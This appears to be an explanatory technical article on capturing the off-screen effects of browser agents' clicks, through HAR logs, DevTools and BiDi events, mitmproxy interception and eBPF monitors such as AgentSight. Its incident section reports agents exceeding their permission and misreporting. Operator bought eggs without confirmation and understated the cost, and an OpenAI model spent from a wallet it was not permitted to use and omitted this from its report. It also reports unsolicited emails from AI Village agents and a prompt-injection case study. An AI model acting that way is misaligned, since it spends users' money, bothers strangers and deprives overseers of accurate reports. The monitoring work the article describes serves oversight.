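# Recording the effects of browser agent actions that do not appear on screen

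## What can an agent's click do that the screen does not show?

A browser agent is an AI system that operates web pages to carry out a user's tasks, such as paying an invoice or clearing out a mailing list. It opens the site in a browser and works through it one GUI action at a time. A GUI action is a single operation on the graphical interface, such as a click, a keystroke or a form submission. Many agents look at the page through screenshots, so the screenshots, or a video of the session, are the most readily available record when somebody later wants to know what the agent did.

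An off-screen effect is a change that a GUI action causes outside the visible page, such as a payment, a deletion or an email. Many web tasks have these effects because the money, customer records and outgoing emails they involve are on other computers. A screenshot of the page can miss these changes altogether.

### The path of one click

The example from here on is an invented payment. A company's browser agent has to pay a supplier €480. After filling in the form, it clicks "Confirm" at 10:15:02.000.

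An agent needs a description of the page before any click. The agent in *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on general-purpose web agents, receives a screenshot, a numbered list of the elements it can operate, the page's address, the open tabs, the scroll position and a memory of earlier steps. The model outputs one action, which control software passes to the browser.

The page can change between the agent's last screenshot and its click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes pages where a button stays in place and clickable, but the value beside it is no longer the one the agent saw when it planned the step. *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents across different machines, includes a small test of this. With no guard against page changes, the agent intended action A on both attempts, but a separate record of the page's effects showed that its click applied B. Two attempts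 are too few to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that the last screenshot before a click can show the action the agent intended rather than the one its click applied.

Once the click reaches the page, it sets off an event handler, a piece of JavaScript that the site's developers attached to the button. The handler collects the amount and the payee and has the browser send them to the company that runs the payment site. Browsers and servers exchange such messages under a set of rules called HTTP, and a few of its terms come up constantly:

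- A request is a message from the browser that asks a server for something or hands it data.
- A response is the message the server sends back.
- The method is the verb at the head of a request, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something.
- The status code is a three-digit number in the response that gives the outcome in brief: 200 for success, 404 for an address that does not exist, 202 for a request that the server has accepted but not finished processing.
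- Headers are labelled lines that accompany a request or response, for example to state the format of the data.
- The body is the content itself, in this case the amount and the payee.
- A cookie is a small piece of text that a site gives the browser to keep and that the browser attaches to its later requests to that site.
- A session is the run of activity that the server ties to one visitor, usually through an identifier in a cookie.

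The agent works in a browser where the user has already logged in, so its request carries the user's cookie and the server treats the payment as the user's own.

On the server, software looks up the session, checks that the user is allowed to make the payment and records it in a database. It may also queue jobs for other programs, such as sending an email to the supplier, and it often responds before those jobs have run. The response goes back to the script on the page, which determines what the agent sees next. Depending on how the developers wrote it, the script may display a full receipt, change one word or do nothing.

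In the example the page barely changes. Meanwhile this happens:

| Time | After the click | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.000 | 0 | The agent clicks "Confirm" |
| 10:15:02.008 | 8 ms | The browser sends an analytics message, a usage statistic for the site's owner |
| 10:15:02.040 | 40 ms | The browser sends POST /api/payments |
| 10:15:02.095 | 95 ms | The browser sends a timed poll, a routine check for news that has nothing to do with the click |
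| 10:15:02.310 | 310 ms | The server answers the payment request with status 202 and the identifier pay_731 |
| 10:15:04.300 | 2.3 s | The browser sends a status check |
| 10:15:43 | 41 s | The server emails the supplier |
| 10:21:02 | 6 min | The payment shows in the account's activity log |

Screenshots and video show the first row and whatever the page draws afterwards. They do not show what happens between the event handler and the redraw, which is when the payment takes place. A higher frame rate would not help, because the request is never drawn on screen.

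Recording the agent's input more exactly does not capture off-screen effects either. LiteAgent, the tool behind *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), adds listeners to the agent's browser that log every click, scroll and keystroke, and the pauses between them. It saves this log with a video of the screen. These records suit a study of which buttons agents press, but for the €480 payment they would contain a click on "Confirm" and a video of a page that barely changes.

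Researchers who need to know what an agent actually submitted record the network traffic as well as the screen. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites and records what each agent was about to order or book without letting the order go through. For each task, a person first did the job by hand and identified the terminal request, the single request that commits the task, noting its address pattern, its method and the fields its body must contain. When an agent's browser makes a matching request, monitoring software saves the contents and blocks it. The benchmark has five layers of recording: video, screenshots, HTTP traffic, the agent's messages and its low-level browser actions. It leaves out tasks whose consequences no single request contains, such as those with several irreversible steps, so even a complete record of the final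 click would not cover every task an agent might receive.

### Five kinds of off-screen effect

The payment is the clearest example of a request with no visible change. Many sites send such requests by design. For example, a settings page saves a change as soon as somebody flips a switch, and a mail program marks a message as read without displaying a notice. Sometimes the site does show the change, but where a screenshot misses it. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) notes that screenshots lack content that the page has not rendered or keeps inside a dropdown menu. They also miss a confirmation line below the visible part of a long page.

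A click can also start work that the server does later or passes to other systems. The supplier's email goes out 41 seconds after the click, and by then the agent may have closed the tab and reported that it is finished. A log kept in the browser would not contain this email, because the server sent it without involving the browser. Deletions often run in two stages, with the record disappearing from a list immediately and the stored copies being deleted overnight.

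A screenshot of one tab does not show activity in another tab or in a background script. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) lists agent tools that include one for opening and switching between tabs and another for taking a screenshot of the viewport, the part of a page that is in view. Suppose the agent follows an "unsubscribe" link in an email. The link opens a new tab, the new page cancels the subscription as soon as it loads, and the agent returns to the inbox before taking its next screenshot. An effect can also come well after the click. A service worker is a script that runs apart from the page and can send, answer or delay its requests. If the connection drops as the agent submits a form, a service worker can hold the form and send it minutes later. Background activity can also be mistaken for an effect of the click. The timed poll at 95 milliseconds falls between the payment request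 and its response, but it would have gone out even if the agent had clicked nothing.

A page can display a success message even when the action had no effect. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an agent that sends requests directly instead of clicking. The agent tried to switch to another user's identity on a business platform, and the server returned status 200. The switch never took effect because it depended on session state that browser cookies carry but the response did not. No web page was involved, but a page that displays "Done" after every 200 would have done so here, and a screenshot would have recorded the false message.

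Finally, an effect can happen twice because the agent clicked again when nothing seemed to have happened. *Building Browser Agents* describes a tool that pauses the agent until a loading spinner disappears or a success message appears. This is enough on many pages, but the "Confirm" page shows neither. A second click there would send a second POST /api/payments. Unless the server recognised the repeat, the supplier would be paid twice, for a total of €960, and the screen could look the same as it would after one payment.

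### How people found out

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery in February 2025. He had logged the agent in to grocery delivery services and had not thought about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order, moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything, and OpenAI's rules required it to get the user's confirmation before a purchase.

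Fowler had walked away from the computer and learned of the order from a credit card app alert. Operator reported the purchase in its own interface but gave a total of $19.68, which was $11.75 too low, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If so, a screenshot of the checkout would have been no more accurate. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. According to AARP, OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT asks permission before making a purchase or sending an email, and that the company has trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

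The other well-documented case involves an email. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents a computer each and an open-ended goal, which on Christmas Day 2025 was to do random acts of kindness. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 used the ordinary Gmail interface to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, for his work. It then checked that the email had been sent. It saw the "Message sent" notice, the count in the Sent folder go from 58 to 59, and the email at the top of the list. All of this was correct, but the screen did not show the email's effect on Pike, who had not asked for it and complained about it furiously in public.

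That complaint brought the matter to light. Willison (2025) then reconstructed the sequence in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, from the agent's discovery of the address to its click on "Send", using transcripts that the project's replay website loads in the background. He collected them by saving that site's traffic as a HAR file, a JSON list of a browser session's requests and responses. The file records his own visit to the replay site, so it contains the agent's account of its clicks but none of the requests those clicks sent to Gmail.

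Pike was not the only recipient. AI Village's summary, which It's FOSS quotes, describes hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers and complaints from two others. In an earlier two-week stretch, the project's agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and had made up most of the addresses. Gmail shows "Message sent" even when the address is invented, and the failure notice arrives later as a separate email. The screen therefore showed the same notice for an email that angered a stranger and, very likely, for many that reached nobody.

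By 2026, the services themselves were making some of the discoveries. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), cites unnamed sources who say that major US banks are detecting outside agents inside customer accounts. Usually the customer has handed over the login. Some of the agents appear to have taken steps that no customer asked for, though many banks cannot tell whether the customer wanted a given action. The report describes no individual transaction, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. It is weaker evidence than the egg or email cases, but the banks' difficulty is to be expected when an agent's requests arrive under the customer's own session.

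An agent's final report can omit unauthorized actions. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that spent test cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use and left the spending out of its report. The model used a script, not a browser, and the tokens were worth almost nothing. It spent them on June 26, and OpenAI discovered this on September 25 in an audit of earlier runs. The company's internal logs had recorded the model's deliberation over whether it was allowed to use the wallet.

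*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, most of them outside any browser. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. The catalogue can only include incidents that somebody noticed and reported, as METR acknowledges, so it may be missing the worst ones.

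## What does the browser's own network log record?

The browser assembles the payment request, sends it and reads the response, so it can log the whole exchange even when the page barely changes. Chrome and Firefox show this log in the Network panel of their developer tools and can export it as a HAR file. Software that controls the browser can also build its own log from messages the browser sends it while the agent works.

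In the example, a complete browser log would contain four requests: the analytics message, the payment, the timed poll and the status check. It would not contain the click that came before them.

### What a HAR file contains

The JSON in a HAR file stores data as named fields. They give the version of the format, the name of the program that wrote the file and a list of entries, one for each request. The payment's entry might look like this, with the address shortened and several fields left out:

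```json
{
  "startedDateTime": "2026-12-01T10:15:02.040Z",
  "time": 270,
  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": ".../api/payments",
    "headers": [
      {"name": "Content-Type", "value": "application/json"},
      {"name": "Cookie", "value": "session=(removed)"}
    ],
    "bodySize": 50,
    "postData": {
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"amount\":480,\"currency\":\"EUR\",\"payee\":\"supplier\"}"
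    }
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 202,
    "statusText": "Accepted",
    "content": {
      "size": 16,
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"id\":\"pay_731\"}"
    }
  },
  "timings": {
    "blocked": 2, "dns": -1, "connect": -1, "ssl": -1,
    "send": 1, "wait": 265, "receive": 2
  },
  "_initiator": {"type": "script"}
}
```

- `startedDateTime` is the time at which the request began, and `time` is its duration in milliseconds. This request began 40 milliseconds after the click and took 270, so the response was complete at 310.
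- `request` holds the method, the address and the headers. Its `postData` field is the body, the only part of the entry that gives the amount and the payee. The `Cookie` header identifies the user's session, so an unedited file can contain login secrets.
- `response` holds the status code and what the server sent back. The identifier pay_731 is in `content`, under `text`.
- `timings` divides the 270 milliseconds into stages. The request spent 2 milliseconds in a queue and 1 being sent, the server took 265 to start responding, and the response took 2 to arrive. A value of -1 means that a stage did not apply. Here the browser already had a connection open, so it had no need to look up the server or connect to it.
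- `_initiator` is Chrome's addition to the format. The initiator is the browser's note of what started a request, such as the page parser (the part of the browser that reads the page's HTML) or a script.

No standard field describes a GUI action. The closest field in the draft specification by the W3C, the web's main standards body, is `pageref`, which links an entry to a page load. Every request from a page has the same `pageref`, even if the agent opened the payment form several minutes before it clicked "Confirm". The draft allows a free-text comment on each entry, so the software that runs the agent could write the number of the click there, but it would first have to work out which click the request belongs to.

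### An abandoned specification that browsers still use

HAR never became a formal standard. *HAR 1.2 released* (Odvarko, 2010) announced the version in use today. The responsible W3C working group abandoned its draft without publishing it, and the draft now carries the warning "DO NOT USE". Work had slowed by February 2013, when Davies (2013) asked on a W3C mailing list whether anyone was still working on the format and noted that the draft had not changed since August. *HTTP/2 + HAR v1.3* (Nassri, 2016) proposed version 1.3 outside the W3C. The exporter in Chromium (2012), the open-source project behind Chrome, still writes version 1.2.

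Users noticed early that the format recorded little about what caused each request. In the discussion that followed Odvarko (2011), in *Suggestions for HAR 1.3*, two participants asked for an initiator field. One wanted it to distinguish requests caused by the user from those caused by the page or a script, which would have come close to recording the click. Odvarko also listed timestamped page screenshots among the ideas left out of the new version.

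Browser developers have since filled some of the gaps with custom fields, whose names must begin with an underscore. Chromium's exporter adds the initiator, the resource type, any error message and a flag for responses that came through a service worker. Firefox's exporter adds the security state of the connection, according to its code on Searchfox. But under the W3C draft, a program that reads a HAR file must ignore custom fields unless the same program wrote the file. A viewer that follows this rule strictly would ignore Chrome's initiator data and might leave it out when saving a new copy, so investigators should keep the original export.

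The stage timings also need some caution. Davies pointed out that the format assumes each stage directly follows the one before, but browsers may look up a server or open a connection well before they need it. This has little effect on the order of events, which depends mainly on `startedDateTime`. Chromium's exporter sets that value to the time the page issued the request, so any time in the queue comes after it.

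### How the browser produces the log

The DevTools protocol is the interface through which other software observes and controls a Chromium browser. A program connects, switches on network tracking and receives a message, called an event, at each stage of a request. It then combines these events into a log entry. For the payment, the sequence would be roughly this:

| Event or command | What it supplies |
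|---|---|
| `Network.enable` | Switches on network events, before the agent clicks |
| `requestWillBeSent` | At 10:15:02.040: an identifier for the request, its method, address and initiator, and the body if it is short enough |
| `requestWillBeSentExtraInfo` | The headers as the browser transmits them, and the cookies it attached or withheld |
| `responseReceived` | Status 202, the response headers, and whether a cache or service worker supplied the response |
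| `responseReceivedExtraInfo` | The response headers as they arrived, and any cookies the browser refused to store |
| `loadingFinished` | At 10:15:02.310: the total number of bytes received |
| `getResponseBody` | The body, with pay_731, in reply to a separate command |

If the request fails, the log records `loadingFailed` with an error message instead of `loadingFinished`. The server may still have acted on the request, because the connection can break after the server has received the payment.

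The recorder matches these events by request identifier, not by order. According to comments in the protocol definition from Chromium (2017), the two ExtraInfo events can arrive before or after their main events, and some requests have no ExtraInfo events. Both events are experimental, and *Network Domain*, Chrome DevTools' reference for the protocol's stable version, does not list them. A recorder that needs the exact cookies therefore relies on a part of the protocol that may change.

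Redirects can cause a recorder to lose the record of a payment. Many sites respond to a submitted form by redirecting the browser to a receipt page. The browser then requests the receipt under the same identifier as the original POST, and the response to the POST arrives inside the second `requestWillBeSent` event. A recorder that keeps one entry per identifier would overwrite the POST with the request for the receipt. To avoid this, a recorder has to save each step of the redirect separately.

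The events also use two clocks. `requestWillBeSent` carries both the date and time and a reading from a counter that starts at an arbitrary point and only moves forward. The later events in the table carry only the counter reading. Suppose the payment request began at 10:15:02.040, when the counter stood at 5,120.040 seconds, and loading finished when it stood at 5,120.310. The recorder adds the difference, 0.270 seconds, to the start time and gets 10:15:02.310. Chromium's HAR exporter makes the same kind of conversion. If the computer's clock is wrong, every time in the file will be wrong by about the same amount, but the intervals between events will still be right.

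Two details help to link a request to a click, but not every recorder captures them. When a script starts a request, the initiator can include a call stack, the list of functions that were running at the time. To get the call stack, according to the protocol definition, the recorder must switch on the protocol's debugging features as well as its network events. `requestWillBeSent` also has a flag, `hasUserGesture`, for requests that a user's action initiated. Chromium's exporter does not write this flag to the HAR file, so only a recorder that saves the original events will keep it.

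### WebDriver BiDi

The DevTools protocol is specific to Chromium, although other software supports parts of it. WebDriver BiDi is the W3C's protocol for controlling browsers from different makers with the same commands. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026), a working draft dated 29 June with editors from Mozilla and Google, defines five network events. The browser reports when it is about to send a request, when a response starts, when the response is complete, when a request fails, and when the server requires a password.

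These events give the size of a request body but not its contents. For the payment, they would show that the browser sent 50 bytes, but not the €480 amount or the payee. To get the contents, a recorder must set up a data collector before the browser sends the request. The recorder specifies whether the collector keeps request bodies, response bodies or both, and the largest single body it accepts. The recorder can then retrieve a body with `network.getData`.

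Even with a collector, the browser may discard a body before the recorder fetches it. Each browser limits how much it will hold and discards the oldest bodies first when it needs room. A recorder that waits until the end of a long session may therefore lose the payment's body and keep only the event that describes it. It is safer to fetch each body as soon as the request or response is complete. For a redirect, the browser keeps only the final response body.

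The draft also excludes the bodies of requests that don't belong to a tab or a frame (a page displayed inside another page). So if a service worker holds back a form and sends it later, a collector would not keep the body of that later request. According to a note in the draft, this rule could be relaxed.

BiDi provides less initiator data than the DevTools protocol. The draft specifies a call stack only for requests made with `fetch` or `XMLHttpRequest`, the two usual ways for a script to contact a server. The payment request would have a call stack if the page's script sent it with `fetch`, but not if an ordinary HTML form did. Earlier versions had a field that showed whether the page parser or a script started the request. Browsers that follow the current draft leave it empty, and two fields on the request itself, `initiatorType` and `destination`, are meant to replace it. The draft has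 no equivalent of Chromium's flag for user gestures.

Support also varies between browsers. A note in the draft mentions position data that Chrome includes for resources requested by the page parser. As of early 2024, Firefox did not report the initiator in BiDi. The developer jdescottes explained in the Firefox bug report *Add "initiator" to "network.beforeRequestSent" event* that one difficulty was that Firefox produced the network event in its main process, which had no access to the call stack. The developers later decided to handle the stack separately from the rest of the initiator.

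The initiator is optional in the event, so a browser can support BiDi network events without including it. Before relying on the initiator in current Firefox or in Safari, a team should make a test request from a known script and check the initiator in the resulting event. The W3C draft also links to public test results for BiDi implementations.

### Which gaps have tools closed?

`requestWillBeSent` omits a request body that is too long, but includes a flag showing that the request had one. The recorder can raise the size limit when it switches on network tracking, or fetch the body afterwards with `getRequestPostData`. These options recover ordinary text but not uploaded files, because `getRequestPostData` leaves files out of multipart requests, the format that web forms use to send them. If the agent attached an invoice to the payment, the command could return the amount and the payee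 without the invoice.

Other binary data is a smaller problem than it was. React Native's *Network Domain* is a recent copy of the protocol reference that marks which features the React Native app framework supports. It includes a flag for bodies returned in base64, which encodes binary data as text. The stable reference lacks this flag. HAR 1.2 has no matching field for request bodies, although Odvarko proposed one in 2011, so a recorder should store binary request bodies outside the HAR file.

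**Response bodies lost on navigation.** Chromium has traditionally kept response bodies in the renderer, the process that runs and draws a page. When a tab moves to another site, Chromium may start a new renderer, and the old bodies disappear with the old process. For example, if "Confirm" took the browser from the payment site to a bank's site, a recorder that then asked for the payment response could find that the body containing pay_731 was gone, although the log would still show status 202.

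Chromium now has an experimental command, `configureDurableMessages`, that stores response bodies outside the renderer so that they survive the move. It does nothing unless the recorder sets a total buffer size. The storage is in the browser's network service (Chromium, 2025). Selenium's *Class ConfigureDurableMessagesCommandResponse* shows that this browser-automation library supports the command in its bindings for DevTools version 153. An older switch for the same feature is being phased out because it could cause the recorder and the browser to wait for each other indefinitely. With older browsers, the recorder should fetch each body when it receives `loadingFinished`, though a fast navigation can still occur before the fetch.

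**WebSocket messages.** A WebSocket is an open connection that lets the page and the server exchange messages without a new HTTP request for each one. If the payment site used one, the click on "Confirm" might send the €480 instruction as a message, and the log would contain no POST. The DevTools protocol reports the contents of each message in both directions, and Chrome's exporter saves them in a custom HAR field, but a program that ignores this field will miss them. None of BiDi's five network events covers WebSocket messages, so a log built from those events would omit them.

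Even the DevTools protocol's network events do not capture the data that passes through WebTransport, a newer kind of two-way connection. They record only when a page creates, establishes and closes the connection, so the log could show that one was open when the agent clicked, but not what the page sent.

A recorder must turn on network events separately for each tab, each worker, and each frame that Chromium runs in a separate process. If it connects a moment too late to a tab opened by an "unsubscribe" link, it misses the request that cancels the subscription.

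Current tools can prevent this. In Chromium, a recorder can pause each new tab or worker at startup, turn on tracking and then let it continue. In BiDi, a subscription that names no particular tab applies to the whole browser, including tabs that open later. *Service Workers*, a guide for the browser-automation library Playwright, describes events for a browser context, an isolated session that can hold several tabs. These events include service worker requests, which do not appear among the events for a single page.

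Network tracking delivers only events that occur after the recorder switches it on. If somebody connected a recorder at 10:20 to investigate the payment, it would capture any later polls but not the POST from 10:15:02. A BiDi collector added at 10:20 could not recover the body either. Recording therefore has to start before the agent's first action.

Trying to recreate the missing request can repeat the original action. If the current page came from a submitted form, reloading it can submit the form again. The DevTools protocol also has an experimental command, `replayXHR`, that resends an earlier `XMLHttpRequest` with the same address and body. Replaying a payment request this way could cause a second transfer of €480.

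**Beacons sent as a page closes.** A beacon is a small POST request that a page hands to the browser without waiting for a response, and the browser can send it after the page has closed. Sites mostly use beacons for statistics, but a beacon can also change data on the server, for example by saving a draft or ending a session. In DevTools events, the resource type `Ping` covers beacons.

A recorder's connection to a tab ends when the tab closes, so the recorder may receive the event for the beacon but not for the response, or miss both. The setting for durable response bodies does not keep the connection open. Under the BiDi draft, a subscription to the whole browser does not depend on one tab, so the browser should still report the request. It is less certain that the request's body will be available, because a collector keeps bodies only for requests that belong to a page still open in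 a tab or frame. A recorder can reduce the risk by sending the tab to a blank page and waiting a few seconds before closing it, so that the old page closes while the connection is still open.

### When one request appears twice

A service worker can make a single request look like two. In an example from Playwright's guide, the page `index.html` registers a service worker and then fetches `data.json`. The worker intercepts the request, fetches the file itself and passes the response back to the page. Playwright reports two request events for `data.json`, one owned by the frame and one by the service worker.

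The frame's request stopped at the service worker, which had registered a handler for the page's requests, so only the worker's own request could reach the network. On the payment site, the same setup would produce two POST /api/payments events after one click. Anyone counting events would conclude that the agent had paid twice, even though the server had received only one request.

Playwright distinguishes the events in two ways. It attaches the service worker to each request the worker makes, and it flags the response to the page's request if a service worker handled it. Chromium's exporter writes a similar flag to the HAR file. BiDi has no such flag, and its draft still contains a reminder to add service worker fields to the timing data. A service worker's events have an empty `context` field because the request belongs to no tab or frame, but events from other kinds of worker may also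 have an empty `context` field.

A recorder that listens only to the page avoids the duplicate but keeps the wrong event. In Playwright's example, it would record the frame's request for `data.json` and miss the worker's. This makes little difference when the worker passes everything on unchanged. But a worker can also alter a request, delay it or respond without contacting the server. In the last case, the page-level log might show a payment request with a successful response even though the request never left the browser.

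Playwright supports service workers only in Chromium-based browsers, so a test in another browser will not show these duplicate events. Playwright also has a setting that removes the duplicates by blocking service workers, and the DevTools protocol has a command to bypass the workers. Blocking or bypassing them can change how the site behaves, for example by disabling the queue that holds a form while the connection is down. To record what the agent did on the live site, it is better to leave the service worker running, save both events and count only the worker's as a request that may have reached the server.

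## What do proxies and operating-system monitors add?

A recorder attached to the browser can miss a new tab, lose a response body or count one payment twice. Intercepting proxies and system monitors record from outside the browser. An intercepting proxy is a program between the browser and the server that decrypts and records traffic, and can also block it. A system monitor runs in the operating system and observes the programs on the machine. Either can record the €480 payment without the browser's developer tools, but neither records which click caused it.

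### How a proxy reads encrypted traffic

Most websites encrypt their traffic with the TLS protocol, so an ordinary proxy cannot read it. The browser sends the proxy a CONNECT request with the site's name, and the proxy then relays encrypted bytes between them. The documentation of mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy, explains how to read this traffic.

A browser accepts a site's certificate only if a certificate authority that it trusts has signed it. mitmproxy therefore has a certificate authority of its own, whose keys it creates the first time it runs. Somebody installs that authority's certificate on the agent's machine, and the browser then accepts any certificate that mitmproxy signs. The payment would pass through it like this:

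1. The browser connects to mitmproxy and sends a CONNECT request for the payment site.
2. mitmproxy replies that the connection is open. The browser begins to set up TLS and states the name of the site it wants.
3. mitmproxy pauses the browser's connection, opens its own TLS connection to the payment site and reads the site's real certificate.
4. It makes a new certificate with the same site names, signs it and presents it to the browser.
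5. The browser finds the signing authority on its trusted list and finishes setting up the connection.
6. The browser sends POST /api/payments. mitmproxy decrypts the request, records it, encrypts it again and forwards it over the second connection.
7. The response, with status 202 and pay_731, returns by the same route.

The browser and the server each have an encrypted connection to mitmproxy, which decrypts the traffic passing between them. Its log contains the amount, the payee and the session cookie.

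The traffic also has to reach the proxy. *WAREX* (2025) uses mitmproxy to simulate network failures while web agents work. It runs the test system in a sandbox with the certificate installed, and a Playwright setting can direct the browser's traffic to the proxy. For programs without such a setting, mitmproxy has a transparent mode, in which the machine's firewall redirects connections. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* also describes a WireGuard tunnel (a type of virtual private network), which needs no further routing configuration.

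An attacker can use the same arrangement. *User Profiles* (2025), a study of browser security, shows that someone who can edit a browser's profile folder can add a certificate authority and a proxy address, then read passwords or hijack financial transactions. An investigator should keep a copy of the proxy's configuration and any add-ons, because an add-on could have changed the €480 before it reached the server. It is also safer to install the certificate only on a machine set aside for the agent.

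### Traffic that the browser log misses

A proxy records the traffic of any program that connects through it and trusts its certificate. *IPI-proxy* (2026), a tool for testing whether browsing agents follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages, uses mitmproxy instead of a browser extension for this reason. The same setup covers an agent that switches between a Playwright browser, its own HTTP client and a separate retrieval tool. If an agent clicked "Confirm" and then repeated the payment from a script, the proxy would record both requests, but the browser log would contain only the first.

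Browser extensions also send their own requests. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI assistants that run as extensions, used mitmproxy to save the decrypted traffic from each complete browsing session. A proxy even receives the browser's own update checks and extension downloads, as *User Profiles* points out.

A proxy also fills several gaps in the browser log. It does not have to attach to each tab, so it can record requests from new tabs and beacons from closing ones. It can save attached files along with the request bodies, and a later navigation cannot erase the responses it records. When a service worker handles a payment request, the proxy records a single POST if the worker forwards the request and nothing if the worker answers it itself.

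### What can defeat a proxy?

Programs that use certificate pinning accept only particular certificates for a site, so they reject mitmproxy's substitute. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* recommends letting such connections through undecrypted if their contents do not matter, and otherwise modifying the program. Pinning is mainly a problem with apps outside the browser, since Chrome does not enforce its built-in pins against a certificate authority that somebody has installed on the machine.

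Client certificates are more likely to matter for company payments. The server asks the browser for a certificate to verify the user's identity. Because the proxy makes the connection to the server, it needs a copy of the certificate and its private key, and mitmproxy requires the key to be unencrypted. A company may reasonably refuse to store a key that gives access to its bank account this way.

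QUIC, the transport protocol used by HTTP/3, can carry traffic around the proxy. It runs over UDP, while older versions of HTTP use TCP, so a payment sent over QUIC would go unrecorded if the firewall redirects only TCP connections to the proxy. Blocking UDP on port 443 usually makes the browser fall back to TCP, though a site that depends on WebTransport may stop working.

A page's script can also encrypt the amount and payee before it passes them to the browser. The proxy then removes the TLS encryption, but the body is still unreadable because the script's encryption remains. The browser's network log has the same problem, because it records the body after the script has encrypted it.

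Finally, the site may refuse the connection. The server receives mitmproxy's TLS setup instead of Chrome's, and the two can differ in details such as the encryption methods they offer. Bot-detection services compare these details with the browser named in the headers. A block changes the agent's behaviour as well as the record, so running a harmless task with and without the proxy is a useful check before relying on it.

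### What the proxy does not record

The proxy would log the four requests in the example with their addresses, headers, bodies and times. HTTP has no standard field to identify the tab or frame that sent a request. The `Referer` header may give the address of the page, but that address would be the same for two tabs open on the same payment form. The proxy also can't record the call stack or Chromium's user-gesture flag, because the browser doesn't send them.

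The timed poll is harder to tell from an effect of the click in a proxy's log than in a browser log. The poll reaches the proxy about 55 milliseconds after the payment, with the same cookie and possibly over the same connection. A browser log could show that a timer function started the poll. With only the proxy's log, an investigator would have to recognise the poll by its address or notice that it also occurs when the agent is idle.

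### Monitoring from inside the operating system

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls to request that it open files, start other programs or send data over the network. eBPF is a technology for running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how eBPF programs record events in the operating system. A verifier in the kernel checks each program and rejects it if the verifier cannot establish, for example, that the program's memory accesses are valid. Once loaded, the program attaches to a hook, such as the start of a new process, and runs whenever that event occurs. It writes its records to a buffer, and ordinary software collects them from there. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) rates eBPF as the most promising way to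 capture such events, but notes that its robustness depends on which kernel interfaces the probes use.

System calls alone would show only that a browser process sent some bytes to a certain address, because the browser encrypts the payment request before it reaches the kernel. To get the contents, a monitor attaches probes to the encryption functions inside the browser. One probe copies data just before encryption and another just after decryption. This method needs no installed certificate and leaves the connection unchanged, so certificate pinning and client certificates do not interfere with it.

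The probes do have to find the right functions. eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes a new version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that had its encryption library built into the program and the function names removed. The standard probe captured nothing in ten seconds. eunomia's developers eventually found the functions by matching byte patterns against a public build of Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs. Chrome also has this encryption library, BoringSSL, built in. A team that monitors a browser this way should send a known test request after every browser update, because an empty log could mean either that the agent sent nothing or that the probe missed the functions.

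### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to collect two streams of events from an AI agent. The first is the decrypted traffic between the agent and its language model, which contains the agent's instructions and planned actions. The second is system events, such as new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

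The software then matches the streams by checking whether a process descends from the agent, whether an event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a filename, address or command in the response also appears in a system call. A second language model examines the combined trace for suspicious behaviour.

The researchers measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with and without monitoring. The tasks took 0.4% to 4.9% longer with monitoring, and 2.9% longer on average. A browser loading a busy page may encrypt and decrypt much more data than a coding agent does, so monitoring could slow it by a different amount.

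In the first of three case studies, a hidden prompt on a web page told a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 that ran from the page request to the outgoing data, and the second model identified the attack. In the second case, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the third, six coding agents on a shared project delayed one another by locking files. These are demonstrations on chosen cases and don't measure how many attacks AgentSight would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

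None of the three involved a browser agent. The project has a separate tool, `browsertrace`, for reading decrypted traffic from Chrome, Chromium and Firefox, but the project's code repository, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* (2025), reports no test of the tool with an agent. Most of the supported agents listed on AgentSight's package page are coding tools. According to the page, eBPF cannot trace Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, partly because Cursor's encryption runs in a helper process and a component without function names.

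AgentSight's matching rules would also work poorly for the €480 payment. If the agent connected to a browser that the user had already opened, the browser would not descend from the agent's process, and the filter would drop its events. The model's response might contain only "click element 14", which matches nothing in a system call. The time window would include the payment if the click came immediately after the response, but it would also include the analytics message and the timed poll.

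### Later systems

Three systems from autumn 2026 address parts of this problem. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each exchange with the language model, and the kernel passes the label on to the processes, files and network connections that the exchange affects. In the main test, an agent installed a scheduled job that ran later, outside the agent's process tree and after AgentSight's time window had closed. AgentLoupe traced the job's network connection back to the original exchange. It slowed three Claude Code tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine.

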